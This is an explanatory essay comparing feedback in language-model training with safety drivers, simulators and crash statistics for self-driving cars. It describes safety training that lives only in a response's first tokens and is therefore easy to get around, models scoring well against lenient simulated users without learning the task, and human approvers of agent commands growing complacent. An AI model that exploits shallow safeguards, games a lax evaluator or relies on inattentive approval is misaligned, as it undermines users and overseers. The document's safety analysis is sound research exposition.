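Let $H$ be the number of turns, $R$ the largest reward for one turn, and $\varepsilon_i$ the average difference at turn $i$ between the trained policy's replies and those of the policy that wrote the fixed histories. The difference between the two policies' total rewards, $J(\pi)$ and $J(\pi_{\text{data}})$, is then at most

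$$\left|J(\pi)-J(\pi_{\text{data}})\right|\le R\sum_{i=0}^{H-1}(H-i)\,\varepsilon_i$$

Early differences count most because a different reply at one turn can change the history for every later turn. If $\varepsilon_i$ is the same at every turn, the sum is $55\varepsilon$ for 10 turns and $210\varepsilon$ for 20. The same formula applies to a simulated user if $\varepsilon_i$ is the difference between the simulated user's replies and a real person's, so an unrealistic simulator can also cause problems that grow with the square of the conversation's length.

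Like Ross and Bagnell's bound, this is a worst case. It also counts every difference from the old policy equally, including improvements. The square comes from adding up rewards over many turns. If there is only one reward, at the end of the conversation, as in the experiments by Wang and colleagues, the same argument gives $R\sum_i\varepsilon_i$, which grows only in proportion to $H$.

They trained Gemma-3-4B, a small model, on two tasks, working through mathematics problems with a simulated student and editing a document for a user whose wishes were often unclear. The reward depended only on the final answer or document. The table gives mathematics accuracy in per cent and the edited document's word overlap with a reference version on a scale of 0 to 100.

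| Training | Mathematics | Editing |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 82.3 | 32.2 |
| Fixed conversation histories | 85.0 | 33.8 |
| Simulated user, prompted only | 89.3 | 26.1 |
| Simulated user, fine-tuned on dialogues | 91.5 | 34.6 |

Training on whole conversations made models better at mathematics, but with the simpler user simulator it made them much worse at editing. Wang and colleagues report that such simulators accept wrong answers too readily and sometimes reveal the right one, so a model can do well in training without learning to handle a user who objects. Fine-tuning the simulator fixed this, though the final advantage on editing over training with fixed histories was smaller than the variation between repeated runs.

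The improved simulator was fine-tuned on dialogues from another simulated user, played by the much larger Qwen3-235B, although the paper describes it as aligned with human behaviour. The experiment therefore shows that a better simulator can help, but not that this one resembles real people. It supports the case for letting models practise on their own conversation histories. Because the rewards did not come from human ratings, it does not show whether people's judgements of whole conversations would work as well.

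### The first few tokens

A model's own output can also create an unfamiliar context within a single answer. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared models before and after safety training. On harmful requests, token probabilities differed mostly over the first few tokens of the response. The training had taught the models to begin with a refusal, but had done much less to change how they continued an answer that had already started to comply.

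The RLHF objective helps to explain why. Suppose the starting model opens with a refusal 10% of the time and nearly always completes a refusal it has begun. Raising the probability of that opening to 100% adds $\ln 10\approx2.3$ to the KL divergence, and the rest of the model's behaviour need not change. Once the model always opens with a refusal, it gets almost no practice at recovering from a bad start, as in the example of Australia's capital, so the safeguard depends almost entirely on the first few tokens being right.

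Qi and colleagues added training examples in which a response starts to comply with a harmful request and then turns into a refusal. This made the models more robust against several known ways of getting around their safeguards. Like Pomerleau's shifted images, the examples train a model to recover from an error.

Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, trained a model to produce a special marker when its answer had become unsafe. The software then discards the text before the marker, so the model can start again without the unsafe opening in its context. With Llama 3 8B, the share of unsafe responses fell from 6.1% to 1.5%, and the model was no less helpful. But the model still has to detect that its answer has become unsafe, and the training can only include kinds of unsafe text that developers already know to look for.

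## How does a safety driver's intervention compare with a rater's judgement?

A safety driver who takes over from a self-driving car can stop a mistake before it does harm, and a recording of the takeover shows how to recover. A rater who compares two finished answers does neither. But drivers sometimes react too late or not at all, and when they do take over, no one sees what the car would have done otherwise. Takeovers also provide little evidence about very rare dangers. Developers of self-driving cars use simulators and crash records to study those, but language model developers have only partial substitutes for both.

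### The safety driver's two jobs

Companies that test self-driving cars on public roads usually put a trained driver behind the wheel, who has to prevent crashes and produce information that engineers can use to improve the car. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, which tested cars in Tempe, Arizona, expected its operators to watch the road, keep their hands just above the steering wheel and a foot above the brake, take control in an emergency, and note unusual events on a tablet. These details come from *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board's report on a fatal crash in March 2018.

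Uber originally put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to take notes. The tablet made note-taking easier, and about five months before the crash Uber began testing with a single operator, who occasionally had to look away from the road to use the tablet.

A rater only produces information. The answers in a comparison are often generated only to be compared, so a bad one harms nobody. When a user gives a chatbot's answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, they have already seen it, so the rating comes too late to prevent any harm it causes.

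### Learning from takeovers

Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) explain in *HG-DAgger* why DAgger, in which an expert labels the states the learner reaches, is awkward for human drivers. If the learner has full control, the human turns a steering wheel that has no effect on the car, and people steer badly without feedback. If control switches at random between human and learner, the car seems to respond late, and the human may start to overcorrect. Either way the labels get worse, and a half-trained learner controls a real car for much of the time.

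Their method, human-gated DAgger, lets the expert decide when to take control:

1. Developers train a first policy on recordings of the expert's driving.
2. The policy drives until the expert judges that the car is in an unsafe situation.
3. The expert takes over and steers back to safety without interruption, while software records the expert's actions.
4. The expert hands back control, and the policy drives on.
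5. Developers add the recorded recoveries to the earlier data, train a new policy and repeat the process from step 2.

Let $g_t$ be 1 while the human is in control and 0 otherwise. The action that the car carries out is then

$$a_t=g_t\,\pi_{\text{human}}(x_t)+(1-g_t)\,\pi_{\text{car}}(o_t)$$

and only the moments with $g_t=1$ go into the training data. The human responds to the full situation $x_t$, whereas the car has only its sensor readings $o_t$. This can cause trouble. If the driver swerves around something that the sensors missed, the recording pairs the swerve with readings that show an empty road.

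Kelly and colleagues tested human-gated DAgger on a two-lane road with a stationary car about every 30 metres, in either lane, so that the learner had to weave between them. Behaviour cloning, DAgger and human-gated DAgger all started from the same 10,000 labelled moments and added up to 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In a test with a real vehicle and simulated obstacles, behaviour cloning had one collision and left the road six times, DAgger had one collision and left the road once, and human-gated DAgger had no collisions and never left the road. Behaviour cloning and DAgger each drove only about a kilometre in this test, and Kelly and colleagues treat the results only as a sign that the method deserves further trials.

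In simulation, the human-gated method learned faster and more steadily than DAgger. DAgger became erratic in later rounds, as the learner gained more control, possibly because the delayed response spoiled the human's labels. The last round of human-gated training produced fewer labels than the others because the human seldom had to intervene.

The timing of a takeover is informative too. The learner in this experiment consisted of several neural networks, and Kelly and colleagues used the disagreement among them as a measure of doubt. They recorded this measure each time the human took over and averaged the last quarter of the values to get a threshold. When they started the trained car in situations above the threshold, it collided 12 times as often and left the road 20 times as often as when they started it in situations below the threshold.

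The vehicle test split the safety driver's two jobs between two people. One demonstrated recoveries with a second steering wheel and pedals, while a safety driver watched for real danger. Kelly and colleagues warn that the method doesn't suit tasks where the expert can't recognise and react to danger quickly.

#### Adding rewards

A policy that only copies takeovers can't outperform the person who demonstrates them, as *Harnessing human expertise for high-precision robotic assembly in industrialized construction* (2026) points out. Several newer methods therefore combine takeovers with reinforcement learning. One of them, HIL-SERL, which trains robots on physical tasks, stores each human correction both with the demonstrations and with the robot's own experience, according to *UniIntervene++* (2026). The learning algorithm uses both collections to estimate which actions lead to success, so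 the robot can keep corrections that work and improve on those that don't.

Such methods require the real robot to try things out, which *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) identifies as their drawback. A robot arm can drop a part many times in a laboratory, but a car can't experiment in the same way on a public road.

A takeover can also serve as a judgement. In *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026), an operator uses a foot pedal to take control of a robot arm and hand. Software labels each moment 1 if the human is in control and 0 if not. A neural network learns to predict these labels, and the training uses its predictions as a measure of risk. Each takeover therefore provides both corrective feedback (what the operator does next) and evaluative feedback (the fact that the operator stepped in).

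Human corrections are not always good. *ROVE* (2026) treats takeovers of humanoid robots as mixed in quality because such robots are hard to operate remotely. It cites evidence that the robot's hand can jump if the operator's hand is in a different position when control changes, and that performance can suffer afterwards. The foot-pedal system avoids the jump by starting from the robot's current hand position and copying only the operator's later movements. *BEE* (2026) adds that a correction may be only partly reliable, as when someone moves a gripper in the right direction but turns it the wrong way.

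*UniIntervene++* trains a second agent to decide when to intervene, what to do and when to give control back. A person can still take over if both agents fail. Like replacing raters with an AI judge, this saves human effort but has a similar weakness, because the second agent may miss the same dangers as the first.

### How takeovers differ from ratings

| | Safety driver's takeover | Rater's comparison |
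|---|---|---|
| Timing | During the drive, often with only seconds to react | After the model has finished its answers |
| Kind of feedback | Corrective, with an implied judgement that something was wrong | Evaluative |
| Who chooses the moment | The driver | The developers, through their choice of prompts |
| Can it prevent harm? | Yes, if the driver reacts in time | No, though training on it may prevent later harm |
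| What stays unknown | What the car would have done next | What a better answer would have been |

A takeover has a clear advantage over a rater's judgement when the learner never recovers by itself, because a driver who takes the wheel at the edge of the road demonstrates how to get back.

Drivers choose when to take over, so takeovers also concentrate the data on situations where the car was doing badly. Comparisons on random prompts seldom do this. But drivers can only correct the car in situations it encounters. If a car meets an overturned lorry once in ten million miles, ten million miles of driving will yield about one takeover for that situation, however alert the drivers are.

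A rater sees how both answers end before judging them, but a safety driver has to decide whether to intervene before seeing how a seemingly dangerous manoeuvre ends. Suppose a car moves towards a parked van and the driver steers away at the last comfortable moment. The car may have been about to steer away itself. If so, the takeover was unnecessary, and the recording contains a correction for a mistake that never happened.

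Engineers can try to fill this gap afterwards. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, describes how developers analyse a takeover to estimate what the car would have done and whether it would have crashed. Such an estimate needs assumptions about how other road users would have reacted.

Raters are also easier to check than drivers. Developers can show the same pair of answers to several raters and measure how often they agree, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. A driver's intervention is harder to check this way because a second driver never faces exactly the same moment on the road.

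### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The car's sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and each time it changed the label, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It also could not predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk.

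The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to hold back hard braking for one second in such cases, partly to avoid braking for false alarms and partly to let the operator take over. By then, braking could no longer prevent the crash, and Uber had not designed the system to brake hard just to reduce the force of an impact.

The operator was looking down until about a second before the impact, and she began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. Records showed that a television programme was streaming on her phone throughout the trip, and she spent nearly a third of the trip looking towards where she had put it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

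The investigators describe her distraction as typical of automation complacency, a decline in people's attention when they supervise a machine that seldom fails. In studies of this effect, people detected failures less well when failures were rarer. She had driven the same route 73 times in automated mode. Uber filmed its operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings.

A safety driver's complacency can cancel out an improvement in the car. If a new version needs intervention a tenth as often, but the driver now misses half of the emergencies instead of one in twenty, the number of missed emergencies stays the same.

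A missed takeover also corrupts the training data. A method that learns risk from a driver's use of the pedal or steering wheel treats the absence of a takeover as a sign that the car is driving acceptably. It would label the driving in the Tempe crash as acceptable until 0.02 seconds before the car hit someone. A rater who overlooks a false claim introduces the same kind of error, but someone else can still check the answer later.

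Human experience does not automatically improve the software either. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. Operators told the investigators that they occasionally met pedestrians crossing between junctions, and Uber's training prepared them for it. The software still had no way to handle such crossings.

After the crash, Uber went back to two operators per car and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift. A new camera system alerted the operator in the car and sent a report to a supervisor when the driver looked away from the road for several seconds. Uber also kept Volvo's emergency braking on during automated driving, which it had previously switched off to avoid interference between radars. In Volvo's simulations of the crash, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations without a driver's help.

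Even an attentive safety driver can't always prevent a crash. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that Uber's test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents, mostly minor, while in automated mode. In one of them, a safety driver took control to avoid a head-on collision, and the car hit something else.

#### Counting disengagements

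For years, California required companies testing self-driving cars with safety drivers to report their disengagements and the miles they had driven. Miles per disengagement is not a reliable way to rank the companies, because the number of disengagements depends on the drivers and the routes as well as the car. The state asked for takeovers that safety required, so each company had to judge which ones were necessary.

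Suppose two companies each test for 100,000 miles. The first company's cars get into 10 dangerous situations. Its cautious drivers take over in all 10, and another 90 times when the car would have driven safely without them, so the company reports 100 disengagements. The second company's cars get into 30 dangerous situations, but its drivers take over in only 20 and avoid a crash by luck in the other 10. The second company reports a fifth as many disengagements, although its cars get into dangerous situations three times as often.

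Easy roads also lower the number of takeovers. A company that tests in quiet suburbs will look better than one that tests the same car in a crowded city centre, where there is more to learn. Once a company removes the safety driver, there are no takeovers to count.

### Hard cases in simulation

Developers can use a simulator to train a self-driving car on dangerous situations that are too rare and too risky to learn from on the road. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022) at Waymo and Google tested this in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, using more than 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into 10-second segments.

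To find hard cases, the researchers trained a classifier on about 86,000 human-labelled examples. It predicted whether a segment would end in a collision or near miss if Waymo's existing planning software drove it in simulation. They then selected the segments with the highest predicted danger, including the top 1% and top 10%.

The reward was very simple. It charged the car for coming within a metre of another vehicle, and the charge grew as the gap closed. A similar charge began a metre inside the edge of the road and grew until the car was a metre beyond it. The reward did not cover comfort, traffic rules or courtesy, because the car could learn those by imitating people. The full training objective was

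$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t)\right]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{human}}\left[\log\pi(a\mid s)\right]$$

The first part is the total reward when the policy drives in the simulator, with $\gamma$ slightly below 1 so that later rewards count for less. The second part, weighted by $\lambda$, is the usual behaviour-cloning objective on human driving, and its role is similar to that of the KL penalty in RLHF. Both parts guide the car in situations that appear often in the recordings, but the car depends mainly on the reward in unfamiliar ones.

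Lu and colleagues compared this combination with three other methods. Behaviour cloning trained only on the recordings. Closed-loop imitation let the policy drive in the simulator and trained it to drive like a human, without a safety reward. The third method used only the reward. The table gives the percentage of test segments in which the car hit something or left the road, after training on the hardest 10% of segments. The last column compares how far the car travelled along its route with how far the human driver did.

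| Method | Hardest 1% | Hardest 10% | General test set | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.8 | 3.5 | 3.6 | 98% |
| Closed-loop imitation | 4.2 | 2.6 | 2.5 | 97% |
| Reward only | 4.3 | 4.1 | 5.6 | 71% |
| Imitation and reward | 2.6 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 88% |

On the hardest 1% of cases, the combined method failed 38% less often than closed-loop imitation. On the general test set it failed slightly more often, though the difference is within the variation between training runs. The general set came from a different period than the hard sets, so comparing their failure rates doesn't show how much harder the hard cases were.

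The results also suggest roughly where the benefit comes from, though the methods differ in other ways too. Training the policy in situations its own actions created, without a reward, cut the failure rate on the hardest cases from behaviour cloning's 5.8% to 4.2%. Adding the reward cut it to 2.6%. The first improvement resembles the finding that language models benefit from training on their own outputs with several kinds of feedback.

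Choosing harder training examples helped about as much. Behaviour cloning failed in 9.7% of the hardest cases after training on the whole dataset, compared with 5.8% after training on the hard segments. That improvement came from better coverage of difficult situations, without a reward or practice in the simulator.

Some of the extra safety may come from caution, since the combined method covered only 88% as much ground as the human drivers. In further tests, a small reward for progress made the car travel further without much loss of safety.

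The simulator was also seriously flawed because other vehicles repeated their recorded movements and could not react to the car. Lu and colleagues examined 40 failures of the combined method and found that in 15 of them, another vehicle had run into the car after the car departed from the recorded drive. A human driver might have braked. For closed-loop imitation, the figure was 6 out of 40, so the simulator may have exaggerated the combined method's failures more.

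The study supports using rewards in rare situations, but no person judged the car's driving. Software calculated the distances, so the reward is closer to the automatic checks of RLVR than to human ratings. Unlike a distance of half a metre, a reward model's score may not mean the same thing in a situation nobody has seen before.

### How many miles are enough?

Good results in a simulator still leave the question of how safe the car is on real roads. Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to answer it. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles of driving in the United States. As with a test of a language model that finds no failures, 95% confidence requires so many miles $n$ that a fleet with the human death rate would have only a 5% chance of causing no deaths, which gives

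$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln\left(1-1.09\times10^{-8}\right)}\approx 275\text{ million miles}$$

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. That distance is enough only if nobody dies. With one death, the same standard requires about 435 million miles.

Showing that the cars are safer than people takes far more driving. Kalra and Paddock found that if the cars were in fact 20% safer, it would take about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing it at the same level of confidence. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would show that the injury rate is no higher than the human rate.

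Waymo has since driven enough miles to compare injuries meaningfully, and its own analyses have found that its driverless cars are involved in far fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

At the national rate for 2013, people would suffer 77 reported injuries in every 100 million miles, so a large difference over that distance is unlikely to be chance. The comparison still depends on which human drivers Waymo compares its cars with, because the cars operate only in certain places. A distance of 100 million miles is far too short to compare deaths. Human drivers would cause about one death over that distance, and an equally dangerous fleet would have about a one in three chance of causing none.

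#### Construction zones

A car can perform very well on average and still handle a particular situation badly. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. Another tried to pass highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic on Highway 280 in San Francisco. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways starting 11 November, and Waymo suspended its freeway service in other states as well.

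Waymo says that the incidents at the construction site caused no collisions or injuries, so a count of injury crashes would not have included them. The department acted because Waymo's cars kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrective measures and restrictions. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that this was the second halt to the company's freeway service in California that year.

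It is probably no coincidence that three cars made the mistake. Human drivers differ, so one who misreads a row of cones may be followed by another who doesn't. Cars in a fleet generally run the same software, so they are likely to repeat one another's errors. Similarly, a language model may give the same bad answer in thousands of conversations at once.

#### Tesla without monitors

Tesla has also been removing the safety monitors who rode in its robotaxis. On 20 August, Bonk (2026) reported in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* that the Austin fleet appeared to be running without them, but did not cover Tesla's other cities. On 3 September, Tesla announced that its robotaxis had driven more than a million miles unsupervised, up from 380,000 in late July, according to James (2026) in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*.

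Tesla's million miles are too few to show that its cars injure people no more often than human drivers do, since Kalra and Paddock's calculation requires 3.9 million miles without an injury. On the day of the announcement, Tesla also sent dozens of Cybercabs onto the streets of Austin. ABC News' *Musk launches steering-wheel-free taxi service in bet riders lose 'no control' fears* (2026) reports that they have no steering wheel or brake pedal, so a passenger can't take over as a safety driver would.

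### What do language models have instead?

#### Simulators

Language models can practise in simulators too, and for some tasks the simulator is almost identical to the real setting. A programming agent can work on a copy of a company's files, where deleting the wrong file does no damage, and software can test the result. Conversations are harder to simulate because the simulator needs a believable user.

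Standard RLHF has much the same flaw as Waymo's replayed traffic because its conversation histories are fixed. A simulated user can respond to the model but may be too easily satisfied, as Wang and colleagues found. Comforting someone or giving advice also has no measure equivalent to the distance to the next car, so developers have to use a person, a reward model or an AI judge to judge the response.

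#### Crash statistics

A car crash usually leaves damage, and often a police report. Crashes can be counted per mile and compared with the rate for human drivers. Bad medical advice from a chatbot may leave no record beyond the conversation, and the user may never find out that it was bad. Nobody knows how many similar mistakes human advisers make per 100,000 conversations, so it's unclear what rate would count as good for a chatbot.

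Williams and colleagues counted misbehaviour in real ChatGPT conversations, which comes close to a crash record, but their AI grader could count only what it recognised. Conversations accumulate much faster than test miles, so recognising failures is probably the main difficulty for language models, whereas the main difficulty for self-driving cars has been driving far enough to observe them.

#### Live takeover

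In an ordinary chat, only the user is watching, and they are usually not an expert and often asked because they didn't know the answer. Most users just ask again or leave, but one who rewrites a paragraph of the model's draft provides something like a takeover, since the new text shows what the model should have written.

A car has to act every fraction of a second, but software can hold back a language model's answer until another program or a person has checked it. Some agents need a person's approval before they run a command or send a message, and that person can take minutes to decide. For actions that can't be undone, this is better protection than a safety driver with two to four seconds to react.

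Approval works only if people read what they approve. Someone who has accepted 200 harmless requests in a row is in much the same position as the operator in Tempe, who had driven her route 73 times. Experiments by Shi and colleagues found a related weakness in raters, who were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when they had some kinds of AI help.

If someone rejects an agent's command and types the right one, the record contains a correction like those in human-gated DAgger. If they only click "no", it contains a judgement, and the agent still has to find the right command.
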